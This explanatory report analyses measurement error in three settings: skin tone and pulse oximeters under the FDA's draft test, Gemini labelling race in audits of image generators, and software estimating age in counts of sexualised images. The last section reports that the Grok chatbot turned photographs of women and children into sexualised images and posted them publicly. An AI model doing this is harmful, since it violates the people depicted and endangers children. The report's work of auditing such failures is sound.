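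There is some evidence that errors at cut-offs affect treatment. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* examined 748 adults with Covid as they moved to intensive care. Median oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but the median saturation in blood samples was 94.4% in white patients, 93.0% in Black or mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian or Pakistani patients. This would be expected if doctors waited for the same reading in everyone, though the study can't rule out other causes of delay. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* covered 87,971 patients and found higher rates of organ dysfunction and death among those with low oxygen that the oximeter had missed. Sicker patients may be more likely to have misleading readings, so this association does not show how many deaths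 the oximeters caused.

The same error can distort the count of breathing disturbances used to diagnose sleep apnoea, because sleep clinics often use oximeters to decide which ones qualify. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer of the disturbances detected from airflow in Black participants than in white ones. If pigment flattens the oximeter's response, as in the pig experiment, some real drops in oxygen will look too small to count. This is the closest medical parallel to an image audit, because both produce a total from many individual classifications.

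### The FDA's proposed test

The international standard for pulse oximeters requires data from only ten people and has no requirement about skin tone. The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends testing each new oximeter on at least 150 healthy volunteers. Researchers lower the volunteers' oxygen levels in a laboratory and compare 20 to 24 readings per person with blood samples, for a total of at least 3,000 pairs.

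Staff first assign each volunteer a shade on the Monk scale by looking at the forehead. At least a quarter of the volunteers must fall into each of three groups: shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. Staff also measure ITA on the forehead with an instrument, and at least half of the darkest group must have a value of −50° or lower. This prevents a manufacturer from filling that group with people at its lighter edge. The analysis uses a second ITA measurement, taken where the sensor touches the skin.

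The oximeter then has to pass three tests:

- The root mean square error for all volunteers must be below 3%.
- Between any two of the Monk groups, the average error must differ by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points between 70% and 85%.
- The same two limits apply to the difference in average error associated with a 100° change in ITA at the sensor.

Measuring skin in two ways is sensible because the Monk groups depend on human judgment and ITA does not. Under the draft, manufacturers would also have to keep volunteers and readings with invalid or missing data in the analysis, and report how many are incomplete. Otherwise a sensor that often failed on dark skin could pass based only on the readings it did produce.

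Martin and colleagues consider the 1.5-point limit too generous. The differences in their study were no larger than that, but they led to many more missed cases of low oxygen in dark-skinned patients. The draft is somewhat stricter than this comparison suggests, because the whole 95% confidence interval must lie below the limit, so a sensor with a measured difference of 1.4 points would probably fail. But a sensor with a difference of 0.6 points could pass easily, and none of the three criteria limits the rate of missed low oxygen, which is the error that harms patients.

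Testing healthy volunteers also leaves out the poor circulation common in intensive care. For sensors marketed for use with weak pulses, the draft suggests checking accuracy with a bench simulator, but elsewhere it says such simulators are "not suitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy" (SpO2 is the oximeter's reading).

### Still a draft

The FDA had not finalised the guidance by October 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the agency's work on pulse oximeters only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, meaning the agency will do so if resources permit. The FDA's 2013 guidance remains in place until the new guidance is final.

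Even a final version would not be binding, and it would mainly affect new products. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA only recommends that manufacturers retest oximeters already on the market. The agency plans to publish a list of devices that have been shown to perform comparably across skin tones, which would give hospitals a reason to prefer those devices and manufacturers a reason to retest.

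The FDA states that the guidance does not apply to oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the agency does not review before sale. Many of the oximeters available without a prescription belong to these categories. In January 2026 the FDA explicitly extended its hands-off policy for wellness products to wearables that estimate oxygen saturation. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that the policy covers these wearables only if their readings serve wellness purposes and do not substitute for an authorised medical device. But someone who is short of breath at home may well rely on a wearable's readings anyway.

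### Applying the test to image classifiers

Auditors could adopt much of this design. Most tests of skin-tone classifiers report accuracy over a whole collection, and the oximeter studies show that such a figure may reveal little about a particular group. A more useful test would require a minimum number of images per group and set a limit in advance on how much the classifier's errors may differ between groups or between generators.

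The test should also concentrate on the boundary that determines the published result. If an audit counts everyone from shade 6 upwards as dark-skinned, only errors that cross that boundary, such as mistaking shade 5 for shade 6, can change the finding. If the generator produces many people near the boundary, as in Maurya and colleagues' audit, the auditor would need many hand-labelled images of shades 5 and 6, and few of shade 1.

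A classifier test would need a larger sample than an oximeter test. An oximeter test can use 150 people because each provides 20 or more readings on a fine scale, whereas a classifier's label is only right or wrong. With 40 dark-skinned faces and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Measuring the difference in accuracy between two groups to within 5 points would take about 280 faces in each.

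The FDA's rule on missing data would change many audits. In Lyu and colleagues' test, the gender detector CLIP-Prob discarded most of the clear images. Under the FDA's rule, its designers would have had to include those images in the analysis.

*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) argues against adjusting readings by a fixed amount for each racial group, because the groups differ in more than their average error. An average correction may be wrong for the individual patient a doctor has to treat. Auditors have an easier task in this respect because they need only the total, which the Rogan-Gladen formula can correct if they know the classifier's accuracies.

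### No blood sample for a generated face

Measuring those accuracies requires a reference, and the references for oximeters and classifiers differ in kind. An oximeter can be checked against a laboratory machine that measures the oxygen in a blood sample directly, and the result does not depend on the patient's skin colour or on anyone's opinion of it, whereas the reference for a generated face can only come from viewers.

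The FDA's design uses the Monk scale only to sort volunteers into groups. If a member of staff chooses shade 7 for someone who should be shade 8, one volunteer ends up in the wrong group, but the blood result is unaffected and the ITA analysis provides a check. In a test of a skin-tone classifier, the shade is the reference, so the same mistake makes a correct label count as wrong or a wrong one count as correct. A classifier can therefore score better by reproducing its raters' biases, such as the race effect that Cook and colleagues found, whereas reproducing its users' assumptions would not improve an oximeter's score.

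Martin and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for measuring skin tone, even with real people, but they could choose an instrument and measure every patient in the same place. An auditor of generated images has to choose a group of viewers to judge skin tone, and that choice can decide whether a classifier passes. In Schumann and colleagues' preliminary test, a classifier that agreed with the American photographers about one person's shade would often have disagreed with the Indian photographers, and no further measurement could show which group was right.

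## A multimodal model as the judge of race in three image generators

An audit that reports race depends entirely on the labeller, because no instrument can measure race. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, as the labeller. They compared its labels with US census data and concluded that three image generators draw too few Black people. That conclusion is robust to plausible labelling errors. Their results for Hispanic people and their ranking of the two generators closest to the census are much less robust.

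### Jobs, places and surnames

Each prompt described "a person who works as a [occupation]", "a person from [geographic area]" or "a person with the last name [surname]", then asked for a photorealistic portrait in the style of an ID photo. None mentioned race. Mucher and colleagues chose these three kinds of prompt partly because US discrimination law treats such details as possible indirect evidence about race. For example, a lender that refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods may be discriminating without recording an applicant's race.

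There were 50 prompts of each kind and 100 images per prompt, so each generator produced 15,000 images. The generators were Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell. Gemini had to put each person into exactly one of five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

The researchers compared the shares for each prompt with the census figures for that job, place or surname. They summarised the comparison with the total variation distance. If *P*(*x*) is the generator's share of category *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the census share, then

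total variation distance = ½ × Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. It equals the smallest fraction of images that would have to change category to match the census. The averages over all prompts were as follows:

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
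| Occupation | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surname | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

For Flux Schnell and Imagen, almost a third of the images for an average prompt would have to show someone of a different race to match the real population. Part of that distance comes from chance. Suppose a population is 60% white, 19% Hispanic, 12% Black, 6% Asian and 3% other. A generator that drew 100 people from it at random would still have an average distance of about 0.06. The averages do not describe typical American jobs or places, because the researchers picked those in which each racial group is most strongly represented.

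### Three hundred images checked by hand

Two members of the research team labelled 300 randomly chosen images. Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between the two annotators and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini. If chance agreement was about 35%, which is plausible for five unequal categories, the annotators agreed with each other on about 86% of the images and with Gemini on about 81%. Gemini was therefore only slightly worse than a second annotator.

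Agreement on the Hispanic category was much weaker. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for three or more labellers, was 0.463. When the labellers disagreed about whether someone was Hispanic, the alternative was White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. Gemini used the Hispanic label more often than either person did, especially for faces that the people labelled White. The two people also often disagreed with each other about this category.

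A random sample of 300 contains few of the images behind the audit's more specific findings. About 100 would come from each generator, and about 33 of Imagen's 100 would come from its geography prompts. Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 people as Black, so the sample would include about one of those 172. The overall kappa therefore gives almost no evidence of how accurately Gemini labels the Black people that Imagen draws.

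Other labellers have trouble with the same categories. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled people in a vast collection of web pictures. They asked three vision-language models for each person's race or ethnicity, then trained a smaller classifier on the pictures where all three agreed. On 648 pictures, kappa was 0.654 between two people and 0.638 between people and the classifier. These values are lower than Gemini's partly because there were seven groups instead of four. Disagreements about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern were common, both between people and between people and the classifier.

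Girrbach and colleagues also tried accepting only the classifier's more confident labels. This raised the share of people labelled white, presumably because the classifier was less confident about other groups. Discarding doubtful labels to improve accuracy can therefore make the estimated racial shares less accurate.

### What the Hispanic label counts

The US census treats Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, and people who report it may be of any race. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge this but use Hispanic as a separate category because the group is large. They therefore compare census counts of people who describe themselves as Hispanic with counts of people in the images whom Gemini labels Hispanic based on appearance.

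This difference can create a gap even when every label is right. Suppose 20% of a town's residents are Hispanic and viewers would take half of them for white. A generator that drew a perfect cross-section of the town would have a measured Hispanic share of 10%, and its distance from the census would be 0.10. Hand labels could not fix this, since annotators also judge by appearance. A better benchmark would be the labels viewers give to photographs of real residents.

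The mismatch makes generators seem to draw too few Hispanic people, while Gemini's overuse of the label makes them seem to draw too many. The two errors may partly cancel, but the published figures do not show by how much. Middle Eastern people are a further complication because the census figures count them as white, but Gemini could reasonably label them White, Hispanic, Asian or Other.

### Vision-language models as labellers

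Auditors were using vision-language models as labellers well before Gemini 2.5. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, a 2023 paper by Runway researchers, used BLIP-2 to measure whether extra training had made Stable Diffusion's images more diverse. BLIP-2 was 99.9% accurate on gender but only 63.4% accurate on skin tone.

Newer models still label gender much better than race. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested several on about 2,000 photographs from FairFace, split equally among seven racial groups. The table gives the accuracy of two widely used open models on pictures that included some background.

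| Label in FairFace | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| East Asian | 87.3% | 91.9% |
| White | 84.2% | 79.9% |
| Indian | 76.1% | 70.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 51.1% | 41.6% |
| Latino | 39.1% | 53.5% |
| All groups | 68.4% | 69.3% |

Both models labelled gender correctly in about 97% of the same pictures. Cropping the pictures tightly around the face lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy in labelling the race of Latino people from 39.1% to 21.1%, so the model must have been using something outside the face.

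The reference labels are annotators' impressions, so some of the models' mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. But Atabuzzaman and Thomas point out that ambiguous faces cannot explain why different models make such different mistakes. One experimental model labelled 63% of Latino faces as East Asian, while a closely related one labelled 37% of them as Indian and 24% as white.

Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 missed about half or more of the Latino faces, while in Mucher and colleagues' test Gemini applied the Hispanic label too often. An auditor therefore cannot rely on an error rate measured on another model, because even the direction of the error might differ.

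Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash itself on images of real people. It identified gender correctly in 96.7% of pictures from one collection and 97.5% from another. The study didn't test race, but it did test whether Gemini could identify which of six countries each person came from. Gemini was correct for 95.8% of people from India and 90.8% from the United States, but for only 73.3% from Brazil and 71.7% from Mexico. It chose Brazil and Mexico too rarely, whereas it used the Hispanic label too often. These results don't contradict each other, because country and apparent ethnicity are different attributes and the backgrounds in the pictures could have helped. They suggest that an auditor should test the exact question and list of answers that the audit will use.

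The same study shows why an auditor should look at how often a model gives each answer. When asked for a Fitzpatrick type, the open model Qwen 2.5 Omni answered type III for 99.8% of the pictures in one collection. Its accuracy was still 50%, because the test counted answers one type away as correct and each type was equally common. Gemini scored 87.8% on those pictures and gave a much wider range of answers.

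The best models may now match expert skin-tone labels more closely than untrained people do. Maurya and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with two other models and 60 volunteers in Munich. GPT-5 mini was 81% accurate at sorting skin tones into three broad bands, compared with 79% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 71% for GPT-4o mini. The volunteers averaged 59%, and the best of them reached 72%. These models improve on BLIP-2, but the pictures and categories differ too much to measure the improvement precisely.

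Specialised face classifiers also have trouble with race. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) cites the FairFace network's accuracy as 93.7% for white people and 75.4% for everyone else, on the dataset the network was built with. DeepFace was correct for 68% of people in the same dataset, about the same as the two open vision-language models.

### How labelling errors change the distance

Suppose that a generator matches the census exactly, that 60% of its people are white, and that Gemini labels a tenth of them as Hispanic. The measured white share falls by six percentage points and the Hispanic share rises by six, so the measured distance is

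½ × (0.06 + 0.06) = 0.06.

The true distance is zero. This error is 30 times the difference of 0.002 between Flux Schnell and Imagen.

The same mistake can also hide a real difference. Suppose the census shares are 60% white and 19% Hispanic, but the generator draws 70% and 9%, so the true distance is 0.10. If Gemini again labels a tenth of the white people as Hispanic, the measured shares are 63% and 16%, and the distance drops to 0.03. Mislabelling cannot change the distance by more than the fraction of images mislabelled, and the change is smaller when some mistakes offset others.

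The published 95% confidence intervals, 0.309 to 0.320 for Flux Schnell and 0.311 to 0.322 for Imagen, do not seem to account for Gemini's mistakes. They are about as wide as one would expect from chance variation in the images each prompt produced. Resampling the labelled images would give intervals like these, but it would carry Gemini's mistakes into every sample.

The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Flux Schnell's distance varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.174. Treating the 150 prompts as a random sample would give a margin of about ±0.028, five times the published one. That uncertainty doesn't matter to readers who care only about these 150 prompts, but the labelling errors still affect the results for those prompts.

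### Which findings survive

The audit does not establish whether Flux Schnell or Imagen is closer to the census. Their intervals overlap almost completely, and Imagen has the smaller distance for both occupations and surnames. Stable Diffusion is probably farther from the census than either. Labelling errors could produce its gap of 0.14 only if they mostly increased its distance and did not do the same for the other two.

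Imagen was the only generator that consistently drew too many Hispanic people in response to geography prompts. This finding is the most vulnerable to Gemini's known error of labelling white people as Hispanic. Imagen also draws more white people than the other generators, which gives Gemini more chances to make that error. If 80% of Imagen's people and 60% of Flux Schnell's are white, relabelling a tenth of them as Hispanic adds eight percentage points to Imagen's Hispanic share and six to Flux Schnell's. Mucher and colleagues warn that the Hispanic results are unreliable.

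Stable Diffusion drew too few Hispanic people for all three kinds of prompt. Gemini's overuse of the Hispanic label cannot be the cause, because it would make such a shortage look smaller. But the mismatch with the census could explain at least part of the shortage, because many people who call themselves Hispanic do not look Hispanic to viewers.

The shortage of Black people is the strongest result, particularly for Imagen. Gemini labelled only 1.1% of Imagen's people as Black, and Imagen fell short of the census for every prompt where the Black share was above 5%. If 10% of Imagen's people had really looked Black, Gemini would have had to miss almost nine out of ten of them, whereas the open models in the FairFace test missed only about one in ten. The audit's colour measurements, which do not depend on Gemini's labels, also found just 40 Imagen faces with a lightness (L*) below 40.

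The model may have labeled some Black people as Hispanic, a confusion that Girrbach and colleagues observed among human annotators. This seems to have been rare here, since the other label was White or Asian in 92% of the disagreements about the Hispanic label. But the sample contained few Black people from Imagen, so it would be useful to check Imagen's images for a city such as Baltimore by hand.

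The finding that Imagen overrepresents white people should also hold despite classification errors. Misclassifying white people as Hispanic lowers the measured white share, so the true excess is probably larger than the published one.

### A Google model judging a Google generator

Google makes both Imagen and Gemini, so Gemini may treat Imagen's pictures differently from other generators' pictures. Researchers have studied a related problem in models that grade text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favor its own writing over that of other models. One possible cause is that a model assigns a high probability to text like its own.

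This explanation does not easily apply to the audit. Imagen is a separate model from Gemini, and Gemini had to name a category, not choose the better picture. Gemini's labels also did not make Imagen look better, since it labeled fewer people as Black in Imagen's images than in those of either other generator.

Shared training material is a more plausible concern. If Google trained both models on similar pictures and captions, Gemini might classify Imagen's faces more accurately than other generators' faces, or might associate the same features with Hispanic people as Imagen does. Either would make Gemini's error rate differ between generators and distort the comparison.

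The measurement in the Runway study is more clearly circular. The researchers used BLIP-2 to select equal numbers of training images of people with light, medium and dark skin, then used BLIP-2 again to evaluate the result. The share of people it labelled as having medium skin rose from 2% to 26%. Some of that increase may be real, but the training could also have taught the generator to produce whatever BLIP-2 labels as medium.

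Hand labels for each generator would show whether Gemini's accuracy differs between them. Mucher and colleagues could start by splitting their 300 images by generator, but a sample of that size could reveal only a large difference. If Gemini gave the Hispanic label to 5% of white-looking people from Flux Schnell and 15% of those from Imagen, detecting the difference reliably would take about 140 white-looking faces from each generator.

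Relabelling all the images with models from other companies would be cheaper. If Gemini labels more people as Hispanic than the other labellers do, and by a similar amount for every generator, the tendency is general. If the excess appears only in Imagen's images, it could be because Google developed both models or because of something about Imagen's style. Adding more generators from Google and from other companies would help to separate these two explanations.

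The University of Virginia's public tool *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias* runs the full audit, with 15,000 new images, on any image generator hosted by the service Replicate. Anyone who uses it on a generator other than the three in the paper should hand-label a sample of its images.

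## Estimating age in the sexualised images made by Grok

Vision-language models also labelled the sexualised images made by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI with a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in huge numbers to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images, and it posted the results publicly. Three organisations used software to measure what it had posted. The best-known estimate, about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days, is extrapolated from 101 images. It probably has the right order of magnitude, but it leaves out any images of children that the software failed to flag.

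### Three counts of Grok's images

The 23,000 figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. Each sampled image represents about 231 images in the full set, so the estimated totals are 3,002,712 and 23,338.

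On the same day, The New York Times published a separate count by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran two models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million, were sexualised images of women, but they did not estimate anyone's age.

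The nonprofit AI Forensics published the earliest count. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 images and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label each person's apparent gender, apparent age and clothing. Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed that subset by hand and found 30 images of "young, sometimes very young, women/girls" in minimal attire, such as underwear or swimwear.

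| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images labelled | 20,000 | 525,000 | about 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What people checked | images of suspected children | a selection | 100 images, plus those of people who looked 18 or younger |
| Main share | 65% sexualised | at least 41% sexualised images of women | 53% with people in minimal attire |
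| Sexualised images of the young | 101 | not counted | 30 |

The main estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. The Center counted men, women and children, and included any photorealistic person in swimwear or underwear. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women. If the same was true of the Center's sexualised images, those of women would make up about 53% of its sample, still 12 percentage points above the newspaper's deliberately conservative figure. TechSpot reports a higher estimate of 85% by the researcher Genevieve Oh. All four estimates indicate that a very large part of Grok's output was sexualised, but readers should not treat any of the percentages as precise.

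The shares of young people differ more, at 0.5% of the Center's sample and 0.15% of Bouchaud's. Chance can't explain a gap that large. But most of Bouchaud's images date from before requests surged on 31 December, and the two reports used different models and rules. Bouchaud's sample also came from only about 8,500 users, and several of its images of teenagers were edits of the same original post. Applying Bouchaud's rate to all 4.6 million images would give about 7,000 instead of 23,000, but Bouchaud didn't extrapolate this way, and the difference in dates alone would make the result unreliable.

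### What software decided and what people checked

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advised some caution about the Center's results because an AI tool had labelled the images. That caution applies differently to the two totals. For the 3 million, software decided whether an image was photorealistic and sexualised. For the 23,000, software first selected images, and people then reviewed them to confirm that the person was "clearly under the age of 18". Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies the software as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and says people checked every image counted as showing a child.

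The Center's own account of its method mentions manual review only for the images of children. A spokesperson described the basis of its estimate more broadly, as "a manually reviewed, representative sample", according to the South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. This description could suggest that people had looked at all 20,000 images.

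The Center gives the accuracy of its software on sexualised images as an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that the software flagged correctly, with recall, the share of relevant images that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score does not show whether false positives or missed images were more common. If the software found every sexualised image but was wrong about 9.5% of those it flagged, F1 would be 95% and the true share would be 59% instead of 65%. If it flagged no images wrongly but missed 9.5% of the sexualised ones, F1 would also be 95% and the true share would be 72%. The total number of sexualised images could therefore be between about 2.7 and 3.3 million, assuming that the software was as accurate on the sample as in its test. Sampling error is only about 30,000 either way.

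We can also learn very little about images of children from this score. Suppose that a detector finds 95% of the children and wrongly flags 0.5% of the adults. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F1 score would be 97%. On 20,000 images of which 100 show children, the same detector would find 95 of the children and wrongly flag about 100 adults. Its F1 score would drop to 65% because this set has far more adults for each child.

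### Errors in a rare group

A false alarm rate that would be negligible in a count of women can thus account for every image in a count of children. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of adults as children would flag 100 of 20,000 images even if none of them showed a child. The Center reported 101 images, so its count would have been very weak evidence without manual review.

An auditor could use the misclassification formula to subtract the false alarms, but only if they knew the false-alarm rate very precisely. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 hand-labelled images of adults, nearly as many as the whole sample. Reviewing every flagged image is much less work, and it was the right choice here.

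However, manual review of flagged images cannot recover those the software missed. In a hypothetical sample of 20,000 images, 60 show children. The classifier finds 48 of these and wrongly flags 100 others. Before review, the count is 148, more than twice the true number. If reviewers remove every false alarm, the count falls to 48, a fifth too low.

The Center's figure is probably also too low. If its software missed a fifth of the images that reviewers would have confirmed, the sample contained about 126 such images, and the total would be about 29,000. The requirement that someone be "clearly" under 18 also excludes many older teenagers. The Center took steps to avoid viewing illegal material, which would lower the count further if it meant leaving some images out.

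Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and count a young-looking adult as a child. If one in five of the 101 images showed an adult, the total would fall to about 18,700. Knowing how many reviewers checked each image and how often they agreed would help to show how likely this is. An error on that scale seems unlikely under a rule that accepts only clear cases, but reviewers could mistake an adult for a 16- or 17-year-old much more easily than for a small child.

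The estimate for children is extrapolated from only 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That is about 20% either way, compared with 1% for the total of all sexualised images. The interval covers sampling error but not labelling mistakes, so it would be no wider if the software had missed half of the children.

To estimate how many images of children the software missed, the Center could have checked a random sample of the 12,894 unflagged sexualised images. This takes a lot of work when images of the group are rare. If reviewers examined 1,000 of the unflagged images and found no child, the rest could still contain up to about 37 images of children, equivalent to some 8,600 in the full total.

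The count also depends on which images are classified as photorealistic. Red Hot Cyber reports a separate estimate of about 9,900 cartoon-style sexualised images of children. This corresponds to about 43 images in the sample, but adding the estimate to the total would raise it from about 23,000 to 33,000. A model that mistook some realistic images for cartoons would therefore lower the main figure, even if it judged every age correctly.

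### How well software judges age near 18

Errors in age estimation matter most for people close to the legal limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of age estimators. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 33 algorithms, with updates to August 2025. The test uses about 11 million official photographs with recorded ages, from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices.

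On the immigration office photographs, which are well lit and face the camera, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years, depending on the algorithm. A good estimator with an average error of 2.5 years will still often put people on the wrong side of 18. If its errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low, the chances are roughly as follows:

| Actual age | Chance of an estimate on the wrong side of 18 |
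|---|---|
| 12 | 3% |
| 14 | 10% |
| 17 | 37% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 22 | 10% |
| 25 | 1% |

These figures matter for Grok because many of the people in its images looked young. In Bouchaud's sample, the women had a median apparent age of 22.5, and 92% seemed to be under 30. If just 1,000 adults in the Center's sample looked exactly 20, an estimator of this quality would put about 260 of them below 18. The 0.5% false alarm rate in the example above would be very hard to achieve with such a population.

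Hanaoka and colleagues point out that an average error is a poor guide to large mistakes, so they also report how often an algorithm takes a minor for someone aged 25 or older. Shops apply a similar rule, Challenge 25, by asking anyone who looks younger than 25 to prove their age. If errors followed a bell curve, an estimator with an average error of 2.5 years would make this mistake for about 0.5% of 17-year-olds. One algorithm from the company Cognitec had that average error but made the mistake for 2.7% of them.

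The rate also rises steeply with age. Cognitec's algorithm put only 0.3% of 14-year-olds at 25 or older. If the models used in the Grok counts err similarly, the children they miss will mostly be older teenagers, and the proportion missed will depend on the ages of the people users targeted.

### Differences by sex and region of birth

Thirty of the 33 algorithms made the Challenge 25 mistake more often for girls aged 14 to 17 than for boys. The error rate also varies by region of birth. The next table gives the percentage of 17-year-olds whom four of the more accurate algorithms judged to be 25 or older.

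| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec (000) | 8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Regula (000) | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Idemia (001) | 4% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Yoti (003) | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

All four made more mistakes on girls than on boys from the same region. Three were worst on girls born in East Africa, while Yoti's was about equally bad on girls born in East Asia. Average errors in a slide presentation, *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), show a similar pattern among people aged 14 to 30, ranging from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women.

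Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and do not estimate skin tone from the photographs. They consider that technically problematic and expect face software to respond to many other features too, such as the shape of the jaw. The regional differences could therefore come from skin colour, facial structure or the mix of people in the training data.

The newest age estimation algorithms have smaller average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In the results of 15 May 2026, the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point.

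These error rates do not apply directly to the Grok counts. By August 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google had an algorithm in NIST's evaluation, and general-purpose models like GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may do better or worse than specialised ones. The pictures also differ. NIST notes that its border photographs, taken with a webcam, often show turned heads and poor light. An algorithm from the company Jumio had an average error of 5.6 years on these photographs, compared with 3.4 on the immigration office photographs. Images on X vary much more than either set, and NIST did not measure the effect of make-up.

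Bouchaud's check of 100 images confirmed the shares for clothing and gender, but it was too small to validate the age estimates, because a random 100 images would include only about two people whom Gemini considered 18 or younger.

One practical remedy is to apply the shops' rule and send every sexualised image with an estimated age below 25 to a human reviewer. The better algorithms in NIST's test would then miss only a few per cent of 17-year-olds, at least on good photographs. But if the people in the Center's sample were as young as those in Bouchaud's, reviewers would have to look at more than 5,000 images, some of them distressing or illegal to view.

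### Apparent age and real age

NIST can check age estimates against birth dates, but estimates for an invented person can only be checked against how old the person looks. Two careful reviewers may disagree about someone who could be 16 or 20, and so count different numbers of apparent minors without either making a mistake.

Generated bodies can make age harder to estimate. In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material, suggests that some generators may have trouble reproducing the physical signs of early puberty convincingly. If so, a generated figure's face and body could appear to be different ages, and the estimate would depend on which one the software or the reviewer relied on.

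A real person in a photograph edited by Grok has an actual age, but the edit can change how old they look. It can make a 16-year-old look like an adult or an adult look 16. A count of children based on apparent age would miss the 16-year-old and include the adult. In Spennemann's small test of another generator, every woman whose age did not match the prompt looked too young. The number of real children users targeted and the number of images that appear to show a child both matter, but they are different measures.

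The Center could measure only the second, because it did not capture the prompts or the original photographs. Its total of 23,338 therefore mixes edited photographs of real children, edited photographs of adults who look like children, and figures that Grok invented from a text prompt. Bouchaud examined some users' requests and found cases where people asked Grok to alter pictures that teenagers had posted of themselves. Such evidence can establish a real person's age much better than another look at the output.

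*Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports a survivor's later allegation that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. This allegation also depends on which photographs Grok used and how old she was in them, so no estimate of apparent age could test it.

The same article reports that Musk denied knowing that Grok had produced "any naked underage images". The Center's count cannot confirm or refute this, because its definition of a sexualised image includes people in swimwear and underwear. Testing the denial would require a separate count of nudity and evidence of what Musk knew.

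### Investigations and the exact count

Governments and X acted before the Center published its estimate of 23,000 on 22 January, so none of their decisions can have depended on it. Conger and colleagues write that Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun to investigate whether the images broke local laws, and TechSpot also lists France, Australia and Brazil. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added limits on undressing people on 14 January. These decisions to investigate or to restrict a feature did not establish that X or xAI had broken the law.

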